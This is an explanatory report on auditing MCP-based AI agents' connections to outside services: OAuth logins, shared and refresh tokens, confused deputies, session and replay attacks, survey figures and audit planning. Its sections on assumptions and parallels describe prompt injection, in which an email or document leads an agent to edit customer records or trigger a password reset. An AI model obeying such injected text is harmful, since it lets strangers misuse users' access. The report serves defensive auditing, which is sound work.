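# Auditing the trust between AI agents and the services they connect to: shared tokens, stored access and persistent sessions

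## How AI agents connect to outside services and what each side assumes

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function that the surrounding program offers the model, such as searching a mailbox or changing a customer's address. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, and ordinary code runs the function. Most useful tools connect to a service that another company or team runs, and these services require credentials. The agent's software therefore holds tokens, which are strings that a service accepts as proof of permission. Some tokens keep working for months after the person who approved them has stopped thinking about them.

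Every connection between an AI agent and an outside service rests on trust assumptions, which are things one system relies on about another without checking. The developers of a tool server may leave out the login because only their own agent can call it, which may be true at first. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports finding such a server on the open internet. It was built for internal use and had no login, so anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 internal records, including customers' names and phone numbers. An auditor's job is to find such assumptions before an outsider does, test them, and decide which failures matter. To do this, the auditor needs to know which program calls which, and with what credential.

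### Hosts, clients and servers

Many agents now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Developers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has three roles. The host is the AI application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The MCP server is a program that offers tools and acts on a service when one of those tools runs. The MCP client is a component inside the host that sends the tool calls. A host creates one client for each server. In an example from MCP's *Architecture overview*, Visual Studio Code creates one client for the server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and another for a server that reads local files.

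Before it can call a tool, the client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the arguments it takes. The host gathers the lists from all its servers into one registry for the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the arguments, and the result goes back to the model, usually as text. The model therefore reads descriptions and results that come from the server. Each request should also carry the client's name and version for debugging and compatibility, but the client's developer can enter any name.

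A host can start an MCP server as a second process on the same machine and exchange messages with it over standard input and output (the "stdio" transport). This local server usually has one client. It takes its credentials from its environment, the settings it receives at start-up, and MCP's login rules do not apply to it. A remote server runs elsewhere, receives calls over HTTP and typically serves many clients. Zhou and colleagues place the local server inside the host's trust boundary but give the remote server the same security duties as any web application. Even a local server may have more than one caller. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* that several agents, scripts or applications frequently reuse one MCP server, sometimes on the same machine.

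### The running example

The rest of this report uses one invented example with illustrative numbers. A company gives 40 support staff an assistant that handles email and looks up customers. The assistant is the host, and it reaches a mailbox service and a customer database through one remote MCP server that the company runs. The server keeps a single read-write token for the database and uses it for everyone. Access tokens, which a program presents when it calls a service, last 60 minutes. Refresh tokens, which it presents only to obtain new access tokens, last 90 days.

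Each of these choices is reasonable. The shared token avoids 40 separate approvals, the 60-minute limit means that a leaked access token soon stops working, and the refresh token means that staff don't have to log in every hour. However, the refresh token also allows one approval to produce as many as 2,160 successive access tokens.

### The first login: from the assistant to the MCP server

OAuth is the standard that lets a program act on a user's account at a service without having the user's password. A separate system, the authorization server, asks the user for consent and issues the tokens. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the MCP client is the OAuth client and the MCP server is the protected service. The sequence below follows MCP's *Authorization* (2026), the July 2026 rules for servers reached over HTTP. It starts just after an employee asks the assistant about a customer for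 the first time.

1. Discovery. The MCP client calls the server without a token. The server refuses with status 401 and gives the location of a metadata document, which lists the authorization server to use. The client fetches that server's metadata as well and finds there where to send the employee and where to collect tokens.
2. Registration. The client needs an identifier at the authorization server, and Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) allows three routes to one. Somebody can register the client in advance. The client can use as its identifier a web address at which its developer publishes a short file with its name and redirect addresses. Or the client can register itself automatically, which is dynamic client registration; the July 2026 rules deprecate this route but still permit it. The company registered its assistant in advance. If its authorization server accepts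 the other routes too, other people's programs can also obtain an identifier there.
3. Consent. The client opens the employee's browser at the authorization server. The link carries the client's identifier, a redirect address, a state value, a PKCE challenge, the scopes it requests and the address of the MCP server. The employee logs in, reads a page that names the assistant, and approves.
4. Code. The authorization server sends the browser back to the redirect address with a code. The client compares the returned state value with the one it sent. It also compares the authorization server's own identifier, where the response includes it, with the one it recorded at the start, so that a malicious authorization server cannot trick it into handing over a code from an honest one.
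5. Exchange. The client sends the code directly to the authorization server, together with the PKCE verifier and, again, the MCP server's address. It receives an access token. Authorization servers need not issue a refresh token as well, but this one does.
6. Tool call. The client repeats the original request with the access token in a header. The MCP server validates the token and runs the tool. Every later request must carry the token too.

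An attacker can send an employee a login link that leads to the real authorization server but gives the attacker's site as the redirect address, where the server sends the code. If the server accepted that address, the employee would log in normally and the attacker would receive the code. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires the address in the link to exactly match one that the client registered beforehand.

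The state value, a random string that the client generates for each login and checks for when the login ends, guards against the reverse attack. Without that check, an attacker could begin a login with their own account, keep the resulting code, and get the employee's browser to deliver it to the assistant. The assistant would then work in the attacker's account, where the employee might save customer details. MCP's rules recommend the state check but do not require it, so an auditor cannot assume it is in place.

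PKCE protects the code in case it leaks anyway. The client generates a long random string, the verifier, and puts only the SHA-256 hash of it, the challenge, into the login link. At the exchange it sends the verifier itself, and the authorization server checks that

SHA-256(verifier) = challenge

Someone who steals the authorization code has at most the challenge, and cannot feasibly recover the verifier from that hash. MCP clients are often desktop programs that cannot hide their own password from the machine's user, so PKCE is, as Zhou and colleagues explain, the main link between the login request and the exchange of the code for a token. Clients must use PKCE, and must stop if the authorization server's metadata does not advertise support for it.

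A token is limited by its scope and its audience. Scope is the set of actions the token permits. If the employee approved only reading, a call to the tool that edits customers should fail with status 403, and the client can then ask the employee for more access. Audience is the service the token is for, and the MCP server must reject a token with any other audience. A server that omits this check may accept a token that an employee gave to a different program, for a different service behind the same authorization server. The client names the audience in a field called `resource`, but it must send that field whether or not the authorization server supports it, so a correct login request is weak evidence that the audience limit is enforced. The deciding test is whether the MCP server rejects a token issued for another service.

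None of these five protections identifies the person or program that later presents the token. The tokens in MCP's standard flow are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A sender-constrained token works only with a cryptographic key held by its rightful user, so a thief who copies the token alone cannot use it.

How much of this a given server does depends partly on its age. The November 2024 version of the protocol left authentication and authorization out of its core and let developers devise their own schemes (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2024). The March 2025 revision added OAuth with PKCE (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and the June 2025 revision added the audience check. Authorization was optional in the March 2025 revision and still is in the July 2026 text, although Zhou and colleagues call OAuth mandatory from March 2025. About 40% of the live remote servers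 they found had no authorization.

### The second login: from the MCP server to the database

The employee's token is used only at the MCP server. The database is a separate service with its own authorization server, so the MCP server must also act as an OAuth client to reach it. The MCP server has its own identifier there, somebody approves its access on a consent page, and it exchanges a code for a separate access token, just as the assistant did. Model Context Protocol forbids token passthrough, which would mean forwarding the employee's token to the next service. The operators of that service might take a forwarded token as a sign that the MCP server had already vetted it.

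Where each user has their own account at the outside service, each user has to approve both the client's login to the MCP server and the MCP server's login to the outside service. Under the March 2025 rules, the client began a login at the MCP server, which sent the browser to the outside service's authorization server. After the user approved there, the MCP server exchanged the resulting code for the outside service's token. It then issued its own token, bound to that approval, and completed the client's login. In June 2025, a dedicated authorization server took over issuing the MCP server's tokens, as Aaron Parecki (2025), who works on the OAuth standards, noted at the time. In November 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced another arrangement, in which the server sends the user to a web page to authorize the outside service and the client's existing token doesn't change.

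The March 2025 rules also required the server to keep a secure mapping between each outside token and the MCP token that depended on it, and to check that the outside token was still valid before accepting the MCP token. This mapping links an employee to that employee's access. The support assistant's database connection has no such link. An administrator approved it once, when the company set up the server, and the server has renewed and reused the same access ever since.

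| | First login | Second login |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth client | The assistant's MCP client | The MCP server |
| Service the token is for | The MCP server | The customer database |
| Who approved it | Each employee | An administrator, once |
| Who works under it | One employee per token | All 40 employees |
| What it permits | The scopes that employee approved | Reading and writing |

So the database receives 40 people's requests under one identity. Huang and colleagues treat this as a general property of MCP, in which the connected systems authenticate only the MCP server and cannot see which agent is behind a call or what the call is for. The database will accept a change made on behalf of the employee who approved only reading, because the token it receives allows writing. Only the MCP server can enforce the restriction, and only if its developers wrote a check into every tool that changes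 something. Without those checks, the server can become a confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority.

Security reviewers used to ordinary OAuth can miss the broader permission, which sits one step past the login in a token that no employee handles. They check the redirect addresses, PKCE and scopes of the login they can see, find them in order, and stop there.

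### Six assumptions to test

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists the parties to a typical deployment: a user, a host, clients, servers, authorization servers, and the databases and other services behind them, often in different organisations. Any handover between two of these parties can rest on an unstated assumption, and the audit tests six such assumptions.

1. The client is the program it claims to be. The employee approves a name on a consent page, and the name comes from the client's registration. That can mislead even when the registration is genuine. As the November 2025 rules in Model Context Protocol (2025) explain, an attacker's program on the employee's own computer can present the public identifier of a well-known client, give a local address for the reply, and collect the code there. The consent page shows the well-known client's real name throughout.

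2. The token is for this service. A developer may believe that the server checks this when it checks something else. A token for the company's payroll system can carry a valid signature and an expiry time still 50 minutes off, and a server that looks at nothing more will let it in.

3. The caller is the one whom somebody authorized. Huang and colleagues imagine an MCP server, built by Google, to which Facebook has granted access on the understanding that only Google's agents will call it. If the server does not distinguish its callers, any agent that can reach it over the network works under Facebook's grant, and nobody has had to steal a credential. They observed three habits among developers. Some servers check nothing. Many obtain authorization once and reuse it for whoever calls next. A smaller number tie it to the caller and require a new authorization when a different one appears. The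 support company's server does make each employee log in, but its database token follows the second habit.

4. The session belongs to this user. A session is state that a server keeps across requests, so that later requests rely on checks made earlier. Suppose the MCP server stores a half-finished customer edit under an identifier. If the identifier alone is enough to retrieve it, any employee who obtains the identifier can open a colleague's edit. MCP itself dropped protocol-level sessions in July 2026, but Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that servers which still need state give the model an identifier to pass back as an ordinary argument, and the same question arises for that identifier, the state handle.

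5. The service's replies are only data. Here the reliance runs the other way, from the agent to the service. Anyone can write to a support mailbox, and the assistant's model reads what they write. Prompt injection is text placed in such data that the model then follows as an instruction. If an email leads the model to call the tool that edits customers, the call arrives from the genuine client, with a valid token, on behalf of a real employee. The login checks have nothing to object to.

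6. Access ends when it should. Say an employee leaves the company ten days after logging in. Their access token lapses within the hour, but the refresh token has 80 days left unless somebody revokes it. The database token does not depend on that employee at all and carries on as before. Long-running work makes the problem harder to wave away, since agents, as Tabata notes, may continue operating long after the user's first interaction, and refresh tokens are what allow them to.

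Each assumption can hold or fail separately, but the damage often depends on two of them at once. An instruction hidden in an email does limited harm if it reaches the assistant of an employee who can only look up customers, and if that restriction is enforced. If the server instead uses a single shared read-and-write token and the editing tool doesn't check the employee's permissions, the same email can lead to a changed customer record.

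## The same weaknesses in conventional software

Most of these assumptions failed in ordinary software long before developers connected language models to mailboxes. Engineers found fixes, and auditors can still base a test on each one. Later surveys show how often developers leave these fixes out.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) explains that Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics on how people used the programming language in a file in that directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files anywhere in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL, and a user who had learned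 that name gave it as the destination. When the compiler tried to open BILL, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The user had no permission to write to BILL, but the compiler did, and its request didn't indicate whether it was using its own permission or the user's. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning that a program's permissions apply to its requests without the program having to choose which permission each request relies on.

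The obvious checks don't work well. If the compiler refused to write in other directories, it would block users with good reason to put their output there. If it refused the name BILL, it would still expose every other sensitive file in SYSX. Hardy points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler the extra permission. Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the user's. That would have protected BILL, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and the system had permissions other than file access.

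Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities, which the programming blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. A capability is a reference that identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without access to BILL would have no capability for that file to give the compiler, and typing the file's name would not grant access.

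The support company's MCP server is in the same position as Tymshare's compiler. The customer number in a tool call corresponds to the file name, and the shared database token corresponds to the compiler's permission over SYSX. A bearer token is less safe than a capability because it carries permission without identifying the record, and the customer number arrives separately. To test for the flaw, an auditor can sign in with a test account that isn't allowed to edit a certain test record, ask the server to edit it, and check that the server refuses. The test is worth repeating whenever somebody widens the server's own access, since Tymshare's compiler became unsafe without any change to its code.

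### Requests the user did not make

Browsers hold ambient authority as well. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, which the browser sends with later requests as proof of the login. Traditionally, browsers sent the cookie no matter which page caused the request. This allowed an attack called cross-site request forgery. For example, a page on an attacker's site could contain a hidden form that submitted itself to the user's webmail, with an instruction to forward all mail elsewhere. The browser would attach the user's cookie to the request, so the attack worked without the attacker ever seeing the cookie. Some browsers now withhold cookies from many such requests by default, but a site can't rely on every browser to do so.

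The fix is to require something that a page on another site cannot supply. A server can put an unpredictable value into its own forms and reject any submission without it. It can also check the Origin header, where the browser identifies the site that the request came from. OAuth's state value applies the unpredictable-value method to logins. Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016), in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*, found that the client must choose a fresh value for every login attempt. Otherwise, a malicious authorization server that sees the value in one login can use it to forge the next. The value can also leak if the page where a login ends contains a link to another site, because the browser may send that site the page's full address, including the state value, in its Referer header. They recommend accepting each value only once and instructing the browser to shorten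 the header.

Many developers left the protection out. Shernan and others found that only 4 of 13 OAuth providers enforced it, and that a quarter of the OAuth-using sites among the 10,000 most popular appeared vulnerable (cited in Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, *OAuch*, 2022).

To test an ordinary site, the auditor logs in with a test account, opens a page at a different web address that submits a change to the site, and checks that the site rejects the change. For an OAuth login, the auditor completes the flow with the state value missing, then altered, then already used, then copied from another browser. The client should abandon the login every time.

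### Sessions that belong to somebody else

In session fixation, the attacker plants a session identifier in the victim's browser before the victim logs in, for instance by setting a cookie over an unencrypted connection. When the victim logs in, the site marks that session as authenticated, and the attacker, who already knows the identifier, can use it too. Session hijacking has the same result, but the attacker steals the identifier after the login.

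A site prevents session fixation by issuing a new identifier at login. It protects against theft by making identifiers unpredictable and marking the cookie so the browser sends it only over encrypted connections. The auditor compares the identifier before and after a login to confirm that it has changed, then presents the old one to see whether it opens the logged-in session.

Session fixation has since turned up in OAuth. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the body that publishes the OAuth standards, describes clients that put a session identifier in the login link, often because the login takes place in a browser that can't access the client's session. An attacker starts connecting an outside account to the client and sends the resulting link to a victim. The victim approves the request at the genuine authorization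 server, and the client stores the victim's access under the attacker's account. If the victim has approved that client before, the server may skip the consent page that could have aroused suspicion.

PKCE doesn't stop this because it ties the code to the login that began with the matching challenge, and here there is only one login, which one person starts and another completes. Before it exchanges the code, the client therefore has to check that the same user did both. An auditor can test this with two test accounts by starting a connection as one employee, opening the link in a browser where the other is logged in, and checking which account the mailbox is connected to.

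### Replayed codes and tokens

Designers can limit the use of a copied bearer token by making it expire soon, letting it work only once, or making it sender-constrained, so that it works only for a client that holds a particular key. OAuth authorization codes work only once. Refresh tokens that are not tied to a key should rotate, meaning that each use returns a new refresh token and cancels the old one. If the old token appears again, two parties must have held it, and the server should revoke the current token as well.

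In *Analyzing the Compliance of OAuth 2.0 Implementations*, Philippaerts and colleagues tested whether authorization codes could be reused by redeeming the same code twice and recording the server's response. Of the 100 providers they examined, 14 accepted a code more than once. Only about half rotated refresh tokens, and 44% of those still accepted the old token. The rest rejected it, but none of them revoked the current token when the old one reappeared, so a thief who used a stolen token before its owner could have kept access while the owner was locked out. An auditor should therefore present the old refresh token and then try the newest one, which should also have stopped working.

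### The mix-up attack and the proofs

The attacks so far exploit a missing check. The mix-up attack worked against clients that followed the OAuth standard as it stood in 2016. It requires a client that deals with more than one authorization server, one of which the attacker controls. Fett and colleagues describe a version in which the attacker alters the user's first, unencrypted request, and a simpler one that needs no access to the network:

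1. The user starts a login with the attacker's server, and the client records that choice.
2. The attacker's server sends the browser on to an honest authorization server, using the client's public identifier there and the state value the client has just issued.
3. The user logs in at the honest server, which returns a code to the client.
4. The client still has the attacker's server on record, so it sends the code there to exchange it for a token.

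The attacker now holds a valid code from the honest server. If the client has no secret with that server, the attacker can redeem the code directly. Otherwise, the attacker can start their own login at the client and insert the stolen code, and the client will log them in as the victim. PKCE alone does not prevent this, because an attacker who copied the client's challenge into the redirect receives the verifier together with the code.

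The browser returned with a code but no reliable sign of which server had issued it. A server identifier in the response fixes this. When the assistant's own login returns a code, its client checks the identifier if the response includes one. An auditor can test this by setting up a second authorization server that redirects to the real one, then checking that the client stops before it sends the code anywhere.

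Fett and colleagues discovered the mix-up attack while trying to prove OAuth secure. They built a mathematical model of browsers, clients and authorization servers, together with an attacker that could send any message it was able to construct from those it had seen. They then tried to prove three properties:

- Authorization: an attacker cannot obtain a user's data at an honest authorization server through an honest client.
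- Authentication: an attacker cannot log in to an honest client as somebody else.
- Session integrity: a login completes only if the user started it, and under the identity the user chose.

The attempt to prove the three properties exposed four attacks, including the mix-up and the leaking state value. In another, a server redirected the browser with the wrong status code (307), which made the browser resend the login form, including the password, to the client. The researchers confirmed the attacks on real software, including Facebook's PHP development kit and the New York Times website. With repairs in place, they proved all three properties.

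An auditor should know what the proof's assumptions leave out. The model had no token expiry, revocation or logout, and it gave every client full access to the user's data, so it did not cover scope. It also assumed that honest parties follow the security recommendations. A deployment could satisfy all three properties even if a former employee's token kept working for months.

Even the fix for mix-up attacks needs updating for clients that connect to many tools. Würtele and colleagues consider services, including AI agent platforms, that let the public contribute toolkits, each with its own login settings. An attacker can contribute a toolkit that collects codes meant for a legitimate one. Giving each toolkit its own return address prevents this only if the client checks that the response arrived at the address belonging to the toolkit it recorded at the start. On a platform that serves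 several companies, the client may also have to check that the company matches.

### How often the repairs are missing

By 2022 OAuth had a security proof and a long list of published defences, so Philippaerts and colleagues tested whether providers had implemented those defences. Their tool, OAuch, registers with a provider like any other client and then breaks the rules one at a time, across 113 test cases. For example, it requests a token without authenticating to see whether the provider refuses. Of the 100 providers they tested, 97 had no defence against at least one known threat. The average provider failed a fifth of the applicable tests for mandatory requirements, and the most popular sites did no better than the rest.

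A missing defence on the provider's side doesn't always mean an attack would succeed, because the researchers assumed a powerful attacker and clients with no protections of their own when they made the count. But when they tried some of the attacks, most worked. OAuch had flagged 22 providers as open to clickjacking, in which a page tricks the user into clicking an invisible consent button, and the attack succeeded on 19.

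They also tested for a PKCE downgrade, in which an attacker who can intercept the login request removes the challenge from it. The client later sends its verifier as usual, but a vulnerable server ignores it because it has no challenge on record. Of the 21 providers that supported PKCE, nine (43%) had this bug. Three fixed it before the researchers tried the attack, which succeeded on the other six.

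Most operators had not known that the defences were missing. Some had left one out because the client could supply it instead, but the researchers found that almost none of the websites they checked that used the larger login providers had PKCE or the equivalent check, so each side was relying on the other. Other operators said that the newest security guidance was only a draft. It has since been published, in January 2025, as *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues.

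*Revisiting OAuth 2.0 Compliance* (Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, 2023) found that providers had improved in two years but that many still lacked basic defences. The nearest equivalent for MCP servers is by Zhou and colleagues, who tested the logins of 119 servers in depth.

| Weakness | 100 OAuth providers (Philippaerts and colleagues, 2022) | 119 MCP servers (Zhou and colleagues, 2026) |
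|---|---|---|
| Does not insist on PKCE with a hashed challenge | All | 81 (68%) |
| Accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 47% | 28 (24%) |
| Accepts an authorization code twice | 14% | 6 (5%) |

The 68% and the earlier 43% measure different things, so they do not show that PKCE protection has got worse. The 43% covers providers that supported PKCE but could be tricked into ignoring it, whereas the 68% also includes servers that merely let a client leave it out. None of the 100 providers in 2022 required PKCE, so all of them would have failed the newer test. The comparison in the table is rough because the two teams chose their samples and tests differently, but it gives no sign that MCP developers handle these older defences worse than web developers did.

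An auditor can repeat much of this work with *OAuch*, which is open source and needs only a test account on the authorization server. It examines only that server, so the client and the MCP server need separate tests.

### How far the parallel holds

Security testers often find familiar flaws in AI agents. In Austin Comstock's *Attacking AI Agents*, a tester reports expecting new kinds of attack on companies' live systems and finding some, but being more surprised by how many flaws were familiar from twenty years of web applications. Blake Crosley's *The Agent Stack Has a 1998 Problem* cites a public vulnerability report from June 2026 about Cherry Studio, a desktop agent program with faulty authorization in the part that handles the end of an MCP login. Crosley argues that the knowledge needed to prevent such bugs already exists, but developers fail to apply it to each new integration.

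The best argument for this view is that ordinary repairs work. If an MCP server accepts the same code twice, its developers can fix that without knowing anything about language models. Safe defaults can also protect servers without any work by their developers. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports that none of the sampled servers on one hosting platform, Smithery, allowed access without a login, compared with 35% of those hosted elsewhere. Smithery puts a login in front of every server it hosts, whatever the developer does. The sample was small, but the result fits Philippaerts and colleagues' conclusion that OAuth clients become safer when the provider makes safe behavior mandatory.

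Registration has changed more. In 2016 a developer typically registered a client with each provider by hand, and in 2022 Philippaerts and colleagues found that none of the 100 providers they studied let programs register themselves. Zhou and colleagues found the feature advertised on 1,118 of 2,428 MCP servers that used OAuth. An agent may need to connect to a server whose developers have never heard of it, and manual registration doesn't scale to that. The drawback of automatic registration, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), is a large number of anonymous clients. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 115 had a flaw in how they registered or recognised clients, while 34 had one of the conventional OAuth mistakes. They deliberately chose servers with automatic registration, so the figure of 115 doesn't show how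 common such flaws are among MCP servers in general. Automatic registration is now common, though, and an auditor who works only from older OAuth checklists could miss it.

Conventional software can also lose the user's identity. Web applications have long used one database account for all their users and checked permissions in their own code, just as the support company's MCP server should. South adds that services often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from the user's own, so it is hard to establish afterwards which of them made a change. South also notes that no widely used protocol supports an agent that serves a group whose members have different permissions. South thinks that existing OAuth works well within one organisation while the user is present.

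The strongest argument that agents change the problem is that they read instructions and data together. Tymshare's compiler received a file name in a fixed place and wrote to that file, whereas a support assistant reads an employee's request and a stranger's email as one text and works out from it which tool to call. In a case described in SC Media's *After the identity fix*, hidden instructions in a document lead an agent to change a customer's email address to the attacker's and trigger a password reset, even though the agent's credentials are correctly limited and short-lived. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because the technology does not separate instructions from data. The Record's report on this guidance adds that the traditional fixes for confused deputies don't apply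 to language models.

That last claim is right about part of Hardy's solution. A capability worked for the compiler because its programmers decided in advance which permission each kind of output would use. Nobody can write that rule for a model that is allowed to edit customer records, and may do so because the employee asked or because of instructions in an email. But capabilities also limit what a deputy can reach, however it makes its choices. Limiting access this way is also close to the NCSC's advice, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, to reduce the likelihood and impact of such attacks rather than hope for a complete fix.

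The two views therefore apply to different parts of the connection. Logins, tokens and sessions have definite rules, so a server that accepts an already used code has failed, whether a person or a model is operating the client. The model's choice of actions can't be passed or failed in the same way, because an assistant that ignores a hundred hostile emails may obey the next one. For that part, the auditor has to assess what the assistant could do if it obeyed a hostile email.

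## Planning the audit: listing connections, credentials and assumptions

The audit starts with a search for connections, because an auditor can test only those that somebody has found, and a company may have more than its security staff know about. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes software security guidance, includes "shadow" MCP servers in its list of ten MCP risks. Developers, researchers or data scientists set these up for an experiment or convenience, often with default passwords and loose settings.

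### Finding the connections

Architecture diagrams and the list of clients registered at the company's authorization server give a first list. Connections that staff made themselves will mostly turn up elsewhere:

- Outside services usually list the programs that hold access to an account. If an employee has connected a personal assistant to the company mailbox, the mailbox administrator can find it there.
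- The settings of AI applications on staff computers name the local MCP servers they start. A network scan misses any that communicate only over standard input and output.
- People leave credentials in configuration files, markdown files and logs, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.
- A scan of the company network can find remote servers. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), an information sheet from the US National Security Agency, recommends regular scans for servers that have no login, have known flaws, lack approval or have open connections to the internet. Servers can change ports, so each scan should be compared with the last.

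Zhou and colleagues ran a similar search across the public internet. They used FOFA and Shodan, search engines that index devices and services, to look for traces of MCP such as its session header, its method names and hostnames that mention it. Merging entries with the same address and port left 28,715 candidates. A script sent each one the message that opens an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server. A company that copies this method should add newer traces, because the July 2026 rules dropped protocol sessions and servers that follow them don't have to send a session header.

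Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29.00%) relied on a static token or API key, a fixed string that the operator gives to callers. A static key keeps out callers who don't have it, but it doesn't show who is calling.

These are shares of servers, and one operator may run several. When the researchers examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely, they removed 387 as duplicates and found another 32 that required no login after all. The search engines also don't cover servers behind company firewalls, so the survey can't show how common it is for servers on internal networks to lack a login.

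The 40.55% also doesn't show how many servers expose anything valuable. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers, whose size they don't give, and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. The exception was the internal customer system with more than 5,000 records. Demonstration servers still belong on the auditor's list because their purpose can change. The NSA gives the example of a simple weather tool that a company deploys without restrictions and later uses for data about people or equipment at a location.

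### Recording each connection

For each connection, the auditor records who can call, which credential the caller uses, who holds that credential, which service it is for, what it permits, how long it lasts, where it is kept, who can revoke it and what the logs show. "Who can call" means everyone who could get a request accepted, including callers the developers did not intend. If nobody knows an answer, the auditor should write "unknown" and assume the least safe answer until someone finds out.

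Suppose the search at the support company turns up one connection that was not in the documents. A team leader wanted weekly reports and installed a local MCP server on a laptop, with a static database key in its settings file. The company now has four connections to record:

| | Assistant to MCP server | MCP server to mailbox service | MCP server to database | Team leader's laptop to database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
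| Who can call | Anyone who can reach the server and has a token | The MCP server, for the employee who is asking | The MCP server, for all 40 staff | Any program running under the team leader's account |
| Credential | Access and refresh tokens for each employee | Access and refresh tokens for each mailbox | One shared access token and its refresh token | One static key |
| Holder and intended service | The assistant, for the MCP server | The MCP server, for the mailbox service | The MCP server, for the database | The team leader, for the database |
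| Scope | Whatever the employee approved | Reading and sending mail | Reading and writing all records | Reading all records |
| Lifetime | 60 minutes, renewable for 90 days | 60 minutes, renewable for 90 days | 60 minutes, renewed ever since set-up | No expiry |
| Storage | The assistant | The MCP server | The MCP server | A plain-text settings file |
| Who can revoke it | The authorization server's administrator | The employee or the mailbox administrator | The database administrator, for all 40 staff at once | Unknown |
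| What the logs show | Employee, tool and time | The employee's account | The MCP server's account | The team leader's account |

The last row shows how hard it would be to investigate an incident. The mailbox log doesn't distinguish an employee's actions from the assistant's, a gap that FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* also warns about. The database log doesn't identify the employee at all. To find out who changed a customer's address, an investigator would have to match the time of the change against the MCP server's log, which may not identify the right employee if two were editing at once.

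### Turning each connection into a test

In comments to NIST, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a mismatch between the fine-grained results that people and agents expect from identity systems and what developers have built. To find such a mismatch, the auditor has to write the expectation as a statement that one observation could disprove. For example, "An employee who approved only reading cannot change a customer record" is false if one such change goes through, but "The database connection is secure" is too vague to test this way.

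| Rank | Sentence | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The MCP server runs no tool for a caller without a token issued for that server. | Look up a test customer with no token, then with a test account's token for the payroll system. |
| 2 | An employee who approved only reading cannot change a customer record. | With a read-only test account, send the server a request to edit a test customer. |
| 3 | The team leader's database key works only on that laptop. | Have the administrator issue a second key in the same way, and use it on another computer to read a test customer. |
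| 4 | The MCP server never opens one employee's mailbox for another. | Put a uniquely worded message in one test mailbox and search for it from a second test account. |

The second test sends the tool call straight to the MCP server, because the assistant might decline to make the edit and the auditor could mistake that for a check in the server. Each test also needs a counterpart that should succeed. If an account with editing rights can't change the test customer either, the refusal may only mean that the tool is broken.

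Most connections need several sentences, because a connection can fail separately on audience, caller and lifetime. The table gives one example sentence for each connection.

### Ranking, and the trouble with scores

The sentences are ranked by who could use the connection if each one were false, what they could do with it, and for how long. If the MCP server accepted callers without a valid token, anyone who could reach it might use all its tools, including the one that edits customer records, until somebody noticed. The sentence about read-only employees comes second because it concerns only the 40 staff, though if it were false they could change any record, and the server's access has no planned end.

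The last two are close. Anyone who copied the team leader's key could read every customer record until an administrator cancelled the key. A fault in the mailbox connection would let 40 colleagues read and send each other's mail for up to 90 days after each login.

Scoring may not settle the order, because the result can depend on how the auditor combines the ratings. Suppose the auditor rates reach, permission and duration from 1 to 5, giving the laptop key 1, 4 and 5 and the mailbox connection 3 for each. The laptop key ranks first if the auditor adds the ratings (10 to 9), but the mailbox connection ranks first if the auditor multiplies them (27 to 20).

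- Adding the ratings gives the laptop key 10 and the mailbox connection 9.
- Multiplying them gives the laptop key 20 and the mailbox connection 27.

The order of the two connections depends on the arithmetic used to combine their ratings, and that choice has nothing to do with either connection. The ratings only rank connections, so a reach of 4 is not twice a reach of 2. The score would be a measurement only if it tracked something observable, such as how often each kind of connection leads to an incident, and a company with four connections has no such record. A company with several hundred may still want a score for sorting them. It should then write down the formula and keep the three separate ratings next to the total, so that readers can see how the total was calculated.

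### What the official checklists add

Auditors can compare their table with guidance from NSA, OWASP and NIST, though the three bodies have written very different kinds of document.

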